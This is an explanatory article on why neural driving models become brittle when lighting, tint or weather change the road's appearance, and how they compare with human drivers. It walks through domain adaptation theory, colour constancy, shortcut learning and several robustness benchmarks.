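# Brittleness of Driving Models under Changed Visual Conditions, Compared with Human Drivers

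## What are distribution shift and brittleness in a driving model?

A driving model is a program that turns a car's sensor data into a decision about where the car should go next. Most current ones contain neural networks, which engineers fit to recordings of driving instead of programming rule by rule. Tomov (2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Motional, writes that today's self-driving cars increasingly rely on such networks. A network like this can drive well on roads that look like those in its recordings and much worse when the same road looks different, for example after dark, in low sun or when the image is tinted. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Researchers call a model brittle when its errors rise steeply under a change that leaves the task solvable.

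Some people argue that because driving models fail when the light or the tint changes and people do not, the models must lack a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a scene will develop and how actions change it. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, comes close to this view when she writes that machine learning lacks top-down reasoning, the use of expectation to fill in what the senses miss. The essay *Humans are very reliable agents* adds that American drivers have only about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Others reply that the training data were too narrow and that human drivers also fail in bad conditions. In an exchange with Steven Byrnes on the forum LessWrong, another writer argued that people's driving lessons come on top of roughly two decades of looking at the world. Byrnes accepts this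 but doubts that any known algorithm could learn to drive competently from the same experience.

Both sides talk about models "failing", but the word covers several different things, which are easier to distinguish once you know how the training works.

### Learning to steer from recordings

Older self-driving systems run separate programs in sequence to find the cars and lane lines, predict movement, plan a path, and steer. An end-to-end driving model replaces these programs with a single trained network that turns sensor input into a planned path or control commands. The survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) gives the simplest case, a network that maps front-camera images to a steering angle. Behaviour cloning means training a driving model to copy recorded human driving.

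The method dates back to at least 1989, the year of ALVINN, a small network that steered a vehicle on public roads. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), ALVINN was trained on camera images paired with a human driver's steering commands. Networks have since become deeper and sensors richer, but according to *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) the central formulation has not changed.

For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind a car's windscreen and recorded video while a person drove. At the same time, they recorded the steering command from the car's internal data network. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in lane. They sampled ten frames a second, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and included extra frames from bends so that the neural network would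 not become biased towards driving straight.

Each frame x now had a label y, the steering command that the human gave. Training repeats one step a great many times: the computer feeds in a frame, compares the network's output f(x) with y, and adjusts the network's 250,000 or so internal numbers to bring the two closer. Over N frames, the quantity to minimise is the mean squared error:

(1/N) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

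The training images have no labels marking the road. The network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that lowers this sum, and in NVIDIA's network some of the internal signals came to trace the outline of the road.

The 72 hours of recordings included day and night, fog, snow, rain and glare from a low sun, so narrow data are a feature of particular models, not of the method. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. But a condition can appear in the recordings too rarely to be well covered. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that most real driving consists of a few simple behaviours plus a long tail of reactions to rare events. An average over all frames therefore mostly reflects the simple behaviours.

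### Error in training and error in use

Let P be the training conditions, written as a probability distribution over frames and their correct actions, and let Q be the conditions in which the car later drives. Data from P are in-distribution; data from different conditions are out-of-distribution. The expected error under P is

err(P) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from P

where ℓ is whatever measure of error one cares about, such as the squared steering error. The expected error under Q, err(Q), is the same average over pairs drawn from Q. Brittleness concerns the gap between them:

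gap = err(Q) − err(P)

Engineers can estimate err(P) by holding back some recordings from training and testing the trained network on them. If the held-back frames are numerous and typical of P, the estimate will be good, but it doesn't measure error under other conditions. Two networks could steer identically on every daytime frame and in opposite directions on the same bend at night, and daytime recordings alone would give engineers no reason to choose one over the other.

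The theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that learn in one setting and work in another, puts this into an inequality:

err(Q) ≤ err(P) + d(P, Q) + λ

*Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) states loosely that the error in the new setting is at most the error in the old one, plus a distance between the two settings, plus a constant. In *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021), the constant is λ, the error of the best single model for both settings at once. One common choice for the distance d, described in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), compares how much two models of the same family disagree in each setting. The pair of networks that agree by day but disagree at night would make d large.

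The inequality gives only an upper bound, so when d is large, a model may fail under Q or do perfectly well. Finding out whether a given network will leave the road at dusk requires testing, because nobody can deduce it from the theory alone. The theorems also mostly concern sorting inputs into classes, so they apply to steering only by analogy.

One common remedy, domain randomisation, widens P by deliberately varying the appearance of the training data so that the model learns to ignore those variations. Another is to use a frozen pretrained encoder, a vision network already trained on very broad image data, which engineers leave unchanged while they train a driving model on its output. They hope the encoder will produce similar outputs for a day frame and a night frame of the same road, which would make d smaller.

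A car can also cause a distribution shift through its own mistakes. The training frames were recorded while a human was steering, mostly well. Once the network steers, a small error puts the car slightly off centre, so the next frame looks a little unlike the recordings and the next error may be bigger. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) calls this the compounding error problem and attributes it to the lack of recovery behaviour in the training data. Bojarski and colleagues addressed it by adding frames from the side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated frames, each labelled with steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

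For this reason it matters whether a test is open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test scores a model's plan against a recording, and the model's actions don't affect the next frame. A closed-loop test lets the model's actions determine the next input. NVIDIA's simulator did this by warping recorded video to match the position the network steered to, and it counted a human intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Mallak and Maalouf (2026) observe in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* that improvements in open-loop tests often fail to carry over to closed-loop safety. A small steering error on a recording might be harmless on the road, where the next command corrects it, or it might start a drift into the kerb.

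### Appearance, layout and lost information

Mallak and Maalouf split driving conditions into five factors (type of scene, season, weather, time of day, and the other road users present) and count how many differ from the training data. For a model trained on dry rural roads in summer daylight, the same kind of road at night differs in one factor, and a city street on a rainy summer night differs in three. This count doesn't distinguish changes in the road's layout, such as moving from country to city, from changes that mostly affect its appearance, such as nightfall.

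Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, separate the two. They write a driving scene as a combination of appearance A and geometry G, where geometry means the layout of the road and everything on it:

P(A, G) = P(A|G) P(G)

P(G) is the probability of each layout, such as a left-hand bend with a parked van, and P(A|G) is the probability of each appearance given that layout. An appearance shift changes P(A|G) but not P(G). The light, colour or weather in the picture differs, while the layout and the correct action stay the same.

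The separation helps in interpreting test results. Footage of rain often comes from different streets than footage of sunshine, so a poor score on a rainy dataset may have little to do with rain. Wang and colleagues therefore took 2,304 real street scenes and had an image generator redraw each in ten styles, including heavy snow, dusk and a vintage photograph, while keeping the human driver's path as the standard for every version. Redrawn rain changes only the image, whereas real rain also lengthens stopping distances and so lowers the right speed, even where the layout is unchanged. A tint over the image is very close to a pure appearance shift.

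Other changes, such as dense fog or a camera saturated by the sun, remove information needed to solve the task. This is called information loss. If two layouts that require different actions produce the same image, no driver who has only that image can be right about both. In the inequality above, λ is then large, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that training only on the old setting cannot be expected to produce a good model for the new one.

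The same change to an image can shift the appearance of some pixels and destroy the information in others. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) brightened images by adding a constant to every pixel value, up to a maximum of 255. Adding 100 turns pixels of 50 and 60 into 150 and 160, which preserves their contrast and can be reversed by subtracting 100. Pixels of 170 and 200 are both clipped to 255, and no later processing of that image can tell them apart. Their steering network, trained in a simulator, was close to its limit when they added 80 and was clearly no longer steering at 120. Because clipping increases with brightness, the result mixes brittleness with information loss in unknown proportions.

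Cummings's example of a lane line under snow is another mixed case. Snow hides part of the line, but the visible part, the kerb and other cars' tracks may show where it runs, so the task is still solvable for a driver who can use these cues. When none of them are left, a competent driver, whether human or machine, slows down or stops.

### The level of error and its growth

Brittleness refers to how much performance changes, and it also occurs in systems unrelated to driving. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) placed computer models of everyday objects against different backdrops and found that an image classifier's average accuracy was five times lower on one backdrop than on another. Brittleness is different from how often a system fails in the first place. The following invented figures show the difference.

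| Invented crashes per million miles | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions | Rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Person | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The machine's crash rate quadruples while the person's rises by half, so the machine is much more brittle relative to their starting rates. But its worst rate is still below the person's best, so it would crash less in any mix of good and bad weather.

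Subtracting the rates gives a different answer from taking their ratio here, because the person's rate rises by 1 and the machine's by only 0.6. The ratio is the better measure of brittleness when drivers start from very different levels, but it makes a driver with almost no crashes in easy conditions look extremely brittle after a few in hard ones, so it is safest to report the rates for both conditions.

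A large enough increase in the machine's rate can outweigh a low starting rate. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that its rate in changed conditions were 8 instead of 0.8. The machine would then be the safer driver overall only if those conditions made up less than about 26 per cent of the miles.

In Wang and colleagues' results, the two measures rank two planners differently, though only modestly. Planned paths are scored out of 100 on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and making progress. A planner called LTF, trained with domain randomisation, dropped by 3.8 per cent, from 85.2 on the original images to 81.9 on the redrawn ones. GTRS-Dense, a different planner with no such training, dropped by 5.8 per cent, from 87.9 to 82.9, but still scored higher than LTF on both sets of images.

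Crash statistics for automated cars need the same care. Each car has an operating domain, the places, weather and hours in which it may drive, so a company that doesn't let its cars drive in fog collects no crash data about fog. The cleanest figures come from rider-only miles, driven with no human driver in the car, because a human driver could step in before a mistake became a crash. Analysts compare these figures with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers adjusted to match the roads and crash types being compared. A favourable result would show that the cars' level of error is low inside their operating domain, but not how fast the error would grow outside it.

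## Why can a tint that people ignore upset a trained vision model?

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. A tinted filter in front of the camera multiplies each of these channels by a fixed factor of its own, the same for every pixel in the frame:

(R, G, B) → (t_R · R, t_G · G, t_B · B)

A yellowish filter might let through all of the red and green light and 80 per cent of the blue, so its factors for the three colours are 1, 1 and 0.8. This is an approximation, because a real filter acts on individual wavelengths, and two surfaces that look identical without it can look slightly different through it. The filter doesn't move any edges or change the correct steering, but a model can still completely fail to detect the road, as a toy example with two surfaces shows.

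### A road detector behind a yellow filter

Suppose a very simple model has to tell asphalt from the dry grass verge beside it. In daylight the asphalt is a faintly bluish grey, (0.40, 0.41, 0.43), and the verge is a light brown, (0.45, 0.40, 0.32). The model subtracts red from blue and labels a patch as road if the result exceeds −0.05. For images taken before the yellow filter is fitted, this is the best possible threshold, because it lies exactly halfway between the scores of the two surfaces.

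| | Blue minus red, no filter | Label | Blue minus red, blue × 0.8 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.03 | road | −0.056 | verge |
| Verge | −0.13 | verge | −0.194 | verge |

The asphalt's blue value drops from 0.43 to 0.344, which takes its score just below the threshold, so the model labels the entire picture as verge. It labels every patch correctly up to a blue loss of about 18 per cent, then mislabels all the asphalt at 19 per cent, with no earlier errors to warn of the failure.

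The filtered picture still contains the information needed to find the edge of the road. The asphalt has 1.34 times as much blue as the verge both without the filter (0.43 / 0.32) and with it (0.344 / 0.256), so a model that compared neighbouring patches by their ratio would find the edge in the same place both times. The failure therefore comes from the model's brittleness rather than from lost information.

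### Dividing out the tint

One repair is to divide each channel by its average over the scene. If the average blue is B̄, the filter turns a pixel's blue into t·B and the average into t·B̄, and the factor cancels:

(t·B) / (t·B̄) = B / B̄

In a frame that is half asphalt and half verge, the average red is 0.425 and the average blue is 0.375. After each channel is divided by its average, asphalt scores 1.147 − 0.941 = 0.21 and the verge scores −0.21, with or without the filter. Engineers call this method gray-world because it assumes that a typical scene averages to grey and that any colour in the average comes from the light or the lens.

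The assumption fails when one colour dominates. If asphalt fills the whole frame, division turns every patch into (1, 1, 1). The same happens if the verge fills the frame, so the model can no longer tell the two apart. A large object can also cause an error. Suppose a blue lorry with the colour (0.20, 0.30, 0.60) fills half the frame, and asphalt and verge share the rest equally. The average red is then 0.3125 and the average blue 0.4875. The asphalt's score after division is 0.88 − 1.28 = −0.40, so the model labels it as verge. The division corrected for the lorry's blue as if it were a tint, even though there was no filter.

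A yellowish patch may be a grey surface behind a yellow filter or a yellow surface in white light. No calculation on the patch alone can distinguish the two. That requires the rest of the scene or the camera's images from a moment earlier.

A deep tint also destroys information that the repair cannot recover, because the camera records a limited number of levels. An ordinary eight-bit image has 256 levels per channel. A filter that lets through 2 per cent of the blue reduces the blue channel to six levels, and dividing by the average spreads those six out again without restoring the ones in between.

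The other limit is the order in which a camera processes a picture. Afifi and Brown (2019) explain in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* that cameras first correct the raw sensor values for the colour of the light, a step called white balance, and then apply nonlinear adjustments to colour and tone before saving the picture. After these adjustments, a factor that was the same for every pixel on the sensor differs between pixels. As an illustration, suppose the camera applies the contrast curve 3v² − 2v³ to each value v. A filter that cuts blue to 80 per cent at the sensor then leaves the asphalt with 69 per cent of its original blue in the saved picture and a white van (0.9 in blue) with 83 per cent, so no single divisor can restore both. Afifi and Brown found that simple per-channel correction gave inadequate results on finished photographs, so they used a more flexible polynomial correction.

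### How people cope with a tint

People see a white shirt as white at noon, under a yellowish lamp and in blue shade, even though the light reaching the eye differs a good deal. Psychologists call this colour constancy, and cameras have white balance to imitate it.

Part of the adjustment happens in the eye. The retina has three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to long, medium and short wavelengths. Each type becomes less sensitive when it receives a lot of light and more sensitive when it receives little. Yellow ski goggles reduce the light reaching the short-wavelength cones, so those cones become more sensitive, and after some minutes the snow looks roughly white again. When the skier takes the goggles off, everything looks bluish for a while. This process is close to dividing each channel by its average, except that the eye averages over the recent past as well as the present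 view, so a passing blue lorry makes little difference. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) mentions evidence that such adjustments matter for robust vision in people and animals, but leaves open whether they would help neural networks in the same way.

The brain also uses the contents of the scene to judge the light. A driver knows that lane markings are usually white or yellow and that tyres are black. In 2015 a photograph of a striped dress became famous because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. The usual explanation is that they made different assumptions about the light in the room. The toy model fails because of the same ambiguity about the light.

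Colour constancy takes time and is usually incomplete, so a strongly coloured lamp still makes a room look somewhat coloured. It also can't recover wavelengths that never reach the eye. Under low-pressure sodium street lamps, which emit almost a single shade of yellow, a red car and a blue car can look the same colour even after the eye adapts. A deep red lens can black out a green traffic light, and at night any tinted lens blocks light the driver needs.

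A second and simpler reason people can ignore a tint is that they hardly need colour to find the road. Anyone can follow a car chase in a black-and-white film. The road's outline, texture and position in the view, and the way it flows past, all remain visible through a filter. So when a driver in yellow glasses stays in lane, we can't tell how much is due to colour constancy and how much to the other cues. Staying in lane is also weak evidence of a sophisticated understanding of roads, since the rescaling in the retina doesn't require any.

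### Why networks come to depend on colour and texture

The toy model failed because it had only a hand-written colour rule. A real network receives the whole image and could learn the outline of the road instead, but whether it does depends on its training.

Shortcut learning occurs when a network picks up a cue that gives the right answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. In untinted recordings, the colour rule and the outline of the road agree on every frame, so both give the same training error. But the colour rule takes one subtraction at one pixel, while the outline requires the network to combine pixels from across the picture. Training adjusts the network in whatever direction lowers the error fastest, which usually favours the simpler cue. Once the network labels nearly every patch correctly using the colour rule, little error remains to push it towards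 learning the outline.

Colour carries real information about where the asphalt ends, so the network's use of it isn't a mistake. Relying on it would do no harm if the car never encountered a tint.

Texture is the best-documented shortcut in object recognition. In one test, Leclerc and colleagues wrapped eight computer-modelled objects, including a teapot, a hammer and a banana, in seven animal skins such as leopard and crocodile. They rendered each combination from many angles. Changing the texture lowered the classifier's accuracy by 90 to 95 per cent on images it had labelled correctly with the original surface. Its answers usually fitted the animal skin better than the object's shape.

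People do nearly the opposite. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) showed children and adults pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape in roughly 88 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on age group, with the youngest group, aged four to six, at 88 per cent. None of the neural networks in the comparison reached a similar level, even those trained on extremely large image collections.

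A yellow filter changes colour but leaves the texture of a leopard skin or a gravel verge almost untouched, so the texture experiments don't predict how a given network will respond to a tint. They do show that networks learn to use cues that people don't, which makes it plausible that some networks use colour in this way.

### Stored statistics that no longer fit

A tint can also upset a network through its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside it to make training more efficient. The best-known type, batch normalisation, converts a signal s into

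(s − μ) / σ

where μ is the signal's average and σ its standard deviation, a measure of spread. (The layer then applies a learned scale and shift, which don't affect the argument.) During training, the computer measures μ and σ on the batch of images it is currently processing. In use there may be only one image at a time, so it normally falls back on stored values from training.

The signal is again blue minus red, in scenes that are half asphalt and half verge. The stored values are μ = −0.05 and σ = 0.08, so asphalt becomes +1 and the verge becomes −1, and the later layers are trained on those inputs. Behind the yellow filter, with the same stored values, asphalt drops from +1 to −0.075 and the verge drops from −1 to −1.8, a value that the later layers never received in training.

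If the computer measured the statistics again with the filter in place, it would get μ = −0.125 and σ = 0.069, and the two signals would return to exactly +1 and −1. The match is exact only because the scene has two surfaces. With more colours in view, new statistics would centre the signals again but wouldn't return each one to its original value. Like the gray-world division, this method also needs a varied scene. In a frame of pure asphalt, σ is zero and the formula can't divide by it. A related method, instance normalisation, measures the statistics separately for each image, so it has no stored statistics to become outdated, but it is fully subject to the dominant-colour problem.

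### Photographs with the wrong white balance

Afifi and Brown measured how much colour casts affect real networks. They point out that photographers tend to discard pictures with a strong cast, so the image collections researchers gather from the web contain few of them. Networks trained on these collections learn from few tinted images because of how the data was collected, not because of how the networks work.

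The main test used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Of its 50,000 validation images, which researchers keep apart from training, 899 were left out because they were greyscale. The rest were each converted into ten versions, making 491,010 test images. Each version imitates a camera with its white balance set for a particular kind of light, from a warm 2,850 kelvin to a cool 7,500, in one of two processing styles. Six well-known networks designed between 2012 and 2015 lost between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points of accuracy.

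The average probably understates the effect of a strong colour cast. The test used only five colour settings, and Afifi and Brown note that one usually looks close to the correct setting, so perhaps a fifth of the test images had hardly changed.

Stale batch statistics can't be the main cause of the loss, because it was just as large in networks without batch normalisation. The original designs of AlexNet and VGG, which account for three of the six networks, have no batch normalisation, and these networks lost 10.2 to 11.2 points. The two ResNets use it throughout and lost 10.9 to 11.1. Stale statistics might matter more in other designs or for stronger tints.

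The losses were much smaller when the task was to label every pixel of a scene. Afifi and Brown ran two networks on 20,000 altered images of indoor and outdoor scenes, and the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by 2.4 and 2.6 percentage points. Finding a road is more like this task than like naming one of 1,000 categories. Some of those categories differ mainly in colouring (one of the paper's illustrations shows Egyptian and Siamese cats), whereas a network can use much more than colour to identify a large surface, including its position and extent.

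All these images came from software that imitates a badly set camera. As a check, Afifi and Brown also processed 518 raw photographs with a range of actual white-balance settings, which gave them 15,098 test images in ten simple categories. AlexNet's accuracy was 79.2 per cent with correct white balance and 73.4 per cent with the varied settings. A much smaller network's accuracy fell from 46.7 to 40.4 per cent. Correcting the colours of the altered images first raised the scores to 77.2 and 46.1 per cent, so the images evidently still contained most of the information the networks needed.

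### People and networks on the same pictures

Nobody tested people on Afifi and Brown's pictures, so there is no human result to compare with the networks' drops in performance. Geirhos and colleagues tested both people and networks on the same photographs, which they altered in twelve ways. The task was to sort the pictures into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise that limited how long the brain could keep processing it. Each experiment had between three and six participants, and together they gave 82,880 answers. The three networks were standard at the time and had been trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

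Two of the twelve alterations changed only colour, one by converting the picture to greyscale and the other by replacing its colours with their opposites. People and networks did about equally well on both. People did better on the other ten, by a small margin for low contrast and by larger margins for blur, rotation and random noise.

The lab comparison finds a large human advantage for many visual changes, but not for changes in colour. This seems to conflict with the ten-point losses from wrong white balance, but the number of categories probably explains much of the difference. If a colour cast makes a network mistake one breed of cat for another, that counts as an error in a test with 1,000 categories but not in one with 16. Finding the road is also a coarse decision, so this evidence suggests that a network trained on varied photographs should still do it fairly well under a colour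 cast. A small driving network trained on a few roads may be less reliable.

The short display also prevented one of the main human defences, adaptation to the tint. The eye needs seconds or minutes to adapt, but each picture disappeared after 200 milliseconds. The volunteers managed with only shape and the other cues.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on the altered pictures. Each network beat the human volunteers by a wide margin on the alteration it had trained on, but the skill mostly didn't carry over to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise, which makes every pixel slightly too light or too dark. The two kinds look much alike to people. Even networks trained on all the alterations except one type of noise were only 11 to 14 per cent accurate on that type. Guessing gives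 about 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise gets over 70.

These results describe networks from 2018 and were soon out of date. Huber and colleagues compared five networks, trained on between 1.3 million and 3.6 billion images, with 146 children aged four to fifteen and nine adults. They altered the pictures with salt-and-pepper noise or a warping that smears details. Their experiments collected 23,474 answers in total. The networks trained on 1.3 million images did much worse than people, but those trained on larger collections matched people or, in some cases, did better. Huber and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Geirhos and others, which found that the gap between people and networks on distorted images had essentially closed.

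Huber and colleagues mainly asked whether people, too, become robust by seeing a great many images. If so, small children should cope badly with distortion and improve as they grow up. The children aged four to six recognised fewer objects than adults overall, partly because they were unsure of some categories, such as clocks and knives. But as the noise increased, their accuracy fell at nearly the same relative rate as the adults'. Huber and colleagues conclude that robustness is largely in place by the age of five. This matters for the argument that learner drivers have already spent two decades looking at the world, because most of the benefit for recognising objects in poor pictures seems to come in the first five years.

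How much data a child has seen by a given age depends on what counts as an image. If every glance counts as a new one, a young teenager has seen about 779 million. The network whose accuracy came closest to the teenagers' had processed roughly nine times as many, going through 3.6 billion images twice for a total of 7.2 billion. Another network, BiT-M, learned from only 14 million different images and was about as robust as children of six or seven. Huber and colleagues also use a more cautious estimate of one new image every eight waking seconds. By that estimate, a child of six or seven has seen roughly 11 to 14 million images, so the child and BiT-M needed similar amounts of data. However, BiT-M went through its images many times, and if those repeats are counted, the child needed less data.

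The choice of photographs favoured people. The experimenters used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies, because they didn't want to discourage the children, and nobody filtered the photographs by what networks could recognise. Each experiment also had only three adult participants.

Even when people and networks were equally accurate, they also tended to get different pictures wrong. Huber and colleagues measured how often two viewers get the same pictures wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On noisy images, agreement averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and networks. For a car, this matters as much as the error rate, because other road users can more easily allow for mistakes they would make themselves than for mistakes no person would make.

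None of these pictures was used to test the effect of a tint. The noisy and warped ones were all greyscale, as were most of those Geirhos and colleagues used.

### Colour changes and steering

A direct test would have a driving model and people drive behind the same filter of known strength. Such an experiment is hard to find in the literature, though a few studies come close to the part that tests the model.

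Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022), in *AutoJoin*, tested a network with NVIDIA's steering design on altered versions of recorded road images. One of the alterations was the tint from the toy example, a single colour channel multiplied by a factor below 1. The network had been trained on unaltered images to predict the steering angle. On one dataset, its average accuracy fell from 86.2 per cent on the original images to 66.2 per cent on images with one alteration each, and its average error more than tripled. These averages combine the colour changes with blur, noise and lens distortion, so they don't show the effect of the tint alone. The test was also open-loop, so it doesn't show which errors would have put a car off the road.

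Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested colour changes separately in closed-loop driving. They trained DAVE-2, a small lane-keeping network of the same NVIDIA lineage, on a human driver's data in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The network completed all ten test roads with normal images. They then repeated the roads with each image alteration at five strengths, which makes 50 drives per alteration in each simulator. They set the maximum strength one step below the point where they could no longer make out the scene themselves.

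| Alteration | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| White balance | 94% | 92% |
| Greyscale | 66% | 88% |
| Saturation increased | 68% | 46% |
| Saturation reduced | 52% | 88% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |

White balance, which adjusts the overall strength of the colours, is the closest of these to a tint, and it did the least harm. The car failed in three of 50 drives in Udacity, each time by running out of time, and in four of 50 in Donkey Car, each time by leaving the road. The drives it completed were less steady. In Udacity, a measure of how quickly the car moved towards or away from the lane centre rose from about 3 per cent of the lane width to about 30 per cent. False colour is far harsher than a tint. It swaps, inverts or averages the colour channels, so a bluish road can come out orange.

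Both columns show results for the same network design, trained in the same way in each simulator, but it completed only 24 per cent of its drives with false colours in Udacity, compared with 82 per cent in the other simulator. Greyscale produced a smaller difference in the same direction. The most likely reason is that colour was a more useful guide to the road in Udacity's artificial landscape, so the network trained there depended on it more. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not test that explanation. If it is right, sensitivity to colour depends less on the type of network than on how its training roads looked.

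DAVE-2 is also tiny by current standards, and its design is about a decade old. The same study tested SegFormer, a more modern network that was trained on other images before it was trained to label every pixel in road scenes. The white-balance changes had no measurable effect on SegFormer, but false colours lowered its average score from 0.66 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect overlap with the correct labels.

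Some driving decisions depend on colour, so models cannot simply be trained to ignore it. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes this problem in robots whose controllers turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training such a controller to withstand changes in lighting can leave it unable to tell colours apart. The paper proposes varying brightness, sharpness, contrast and saturation widely during training, but leaving hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel, unchanged. With this training, a small controller completed 88.8 per cent of its attempts at a colour-dependent task while a spotlight disturbed the scene, compared with 45 per cent when the range of variation was narrower. In normal light, the robot never picked up an object of the wrong colour after either kind of training.

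That keeps the controller sensitive to colour but gives it no practice with tints, because a tint changes hue. The same conflict arises when a driving model has to read a traffic light. If its training includes tints strong enough to make red look green, the model learns to ignore the lamp's colour and rely on its position. It then can't distinguish a flashing red light on its own from a flashing yellow one.

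## How much worse do driving models get when only the appearance of the road changes?

Only colour changed in the simulator, whereas nightfall or snow changes brightness, colour, contrast and texture together. Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect with navdream, a set of 2,304 street scenes restyled without changing the road. The ten styles are heavy rain, heavy snow, light dust, sunrise, sunset, dappled light, a vintage photograph, digital noise, motion blur and the toy-like graphics of a driving simulator. The scenes come from NAVSIM, which leaves out stretches where the car stands still or holds a constant speed, so a model can't score well simply by continuing as before.

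### Three planners on restyled streets

Wang and colleagues tested three planners, which are models that use the view from three cameras and the car's own motion to plan a path for the next four seconds. LTF calculates a single path directly. DiffusionDrive starts from noisy versions of 20 standard paths and removes the noise in a few steps. GTRS-Dense rates a large fixed set of candidate paths and picks the best.

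The test used five of the ten styles and 60 per cent of the scenes. One of two repairs used the other five styles and the remaining scenes for training. The table gives the average score out of 100 on the original images, then on the restyled ones, with the percentage drop in brackets.

| Planner | Original training | Five other styles added | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 (10.1%) | 85.2 → 81.9 (3.8%) | 85.7 → 84.8 (1.0%) |
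| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 (7.9%) | 86.6 → 82.0 (5.3%) | 87.3 → 86.7 (0.7%) |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 (5.8%) | 87.9 → 85.2 (3.1%) | 87.8 → 87.2 (0.7%) |

Each score is the product of two parts:

score = (product of four rule scores) × (weighted average of five quality scores)

The rule scores cover at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable surface, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The quality scores cover progress, lane keeping, the time left before a possible collision, and two measures of comfort. A planner loses no points for a violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene.

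When the images were restyled, LTF's average score for staying on the drivable surface fell from 92.4 to 87.5, and its average for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 97.8 to 94.7. The product of its four rule averages fell by 10 per cent, from 0.894 to 0.804, about as much as its overall score fell. So most of LTF's loss probably comes from a minority of plans that break a rule outright, with the rest nearly as good as before.

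For GTRS-Dense, the same multiplication gives a drop of only 3.4 per cent, out of a total of 5.8 per cent. Much of the rest comes from slower driving, since the planner's progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9. In one restyled scene, it planned to hardly move. Slowing down in heavy snow would be sensible in a real car, but the benchmark compares the plan with a human who drove in the original weather. Some of the drop may therefore reflect reasonable caution.

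### How serious the drop is

Wang and colleagues' phrase "catastrophic performance collapse" is too strong for the average results, because even LTF keeps about 90 per cent of its score. Difficult traffic lowers LTF's score more than restyling does. On 244 especially hard real scenes with ordinary images, it scored 68.9, compared with 84.7 on NAVSIM's standard test.

The collision scores look worse, because all three planners' shortfalls from a perfect 100 more than doubled. LTF's grew from 2.2 to 5.3, DiffusionDrive's from 1.6 to 3.4 and GTRS-Dense's from 1.0 to 2.3. By the ratio measure, these planners are brittle. The shortfalls aren't crash rates on real roads, though. If 2.2 per cent of LTF's four-second plans ended in a crash, it would be unusable even in perfect light. The test scenes are harder than ordinary driving, and each plan runs for four seconds without correction, while a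 real car would normally replan several times in that period.

A model's behaviour in a single scene can fairly be called brittle. In one heavy-snow picture, LTF's path leaves the road and hits the kerb. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate score for each style, so one or two severe styles might account for much of the average drop.

### Two repairs

Wang and colleagues tried domain randomisation as one of the repairs. They added the reserved scenes in the other five styles to the planners' training data, about 4,600 restyled scenes in all. This reduced LTF's drop from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, but DiffusionDrive's only from 7.9 to 5.3 per cent. A larger and more varied set might have reduced the drops further.

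The other repair replaced each planner's image network with DINOv3, a frozen encoder pretrained on unlabelled images. Wang and colleagues then trained the rest of each planner on ordinary driving images, without any restyled ones. The drop still shrank to 1.0 per cent for LTF and 0.7 per cent for the other two.

This result also makes it unlikely that the original drops came from information lost in restyling. Heavy snow hides lane lines and motion blur smears distant cars, which a planner may need to see, but LTF with the frozen encoder scored 84.8 on the same restyled pictures, less than a point below its score on the original pictures. The restyled pictures evidently still contained nearly everything the task required.

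DINOv3 differs from LTF's original image network in size and training data, as well as in being frozen. To find out how much the freezing mattered, Wang and colleagues trained LTF twice with a smaller version of DINOv3, once with the encoder frozen and once with it fine-tuned, meaning that training on the driving data adjusted it too. Both planners scored 86.4 on the original images. On the restyled ones, the frozen version fell to 84.5, a drop of 2.2 per cent, and the fine-tuned version to 79.9, a drop of 7.5 per cent.

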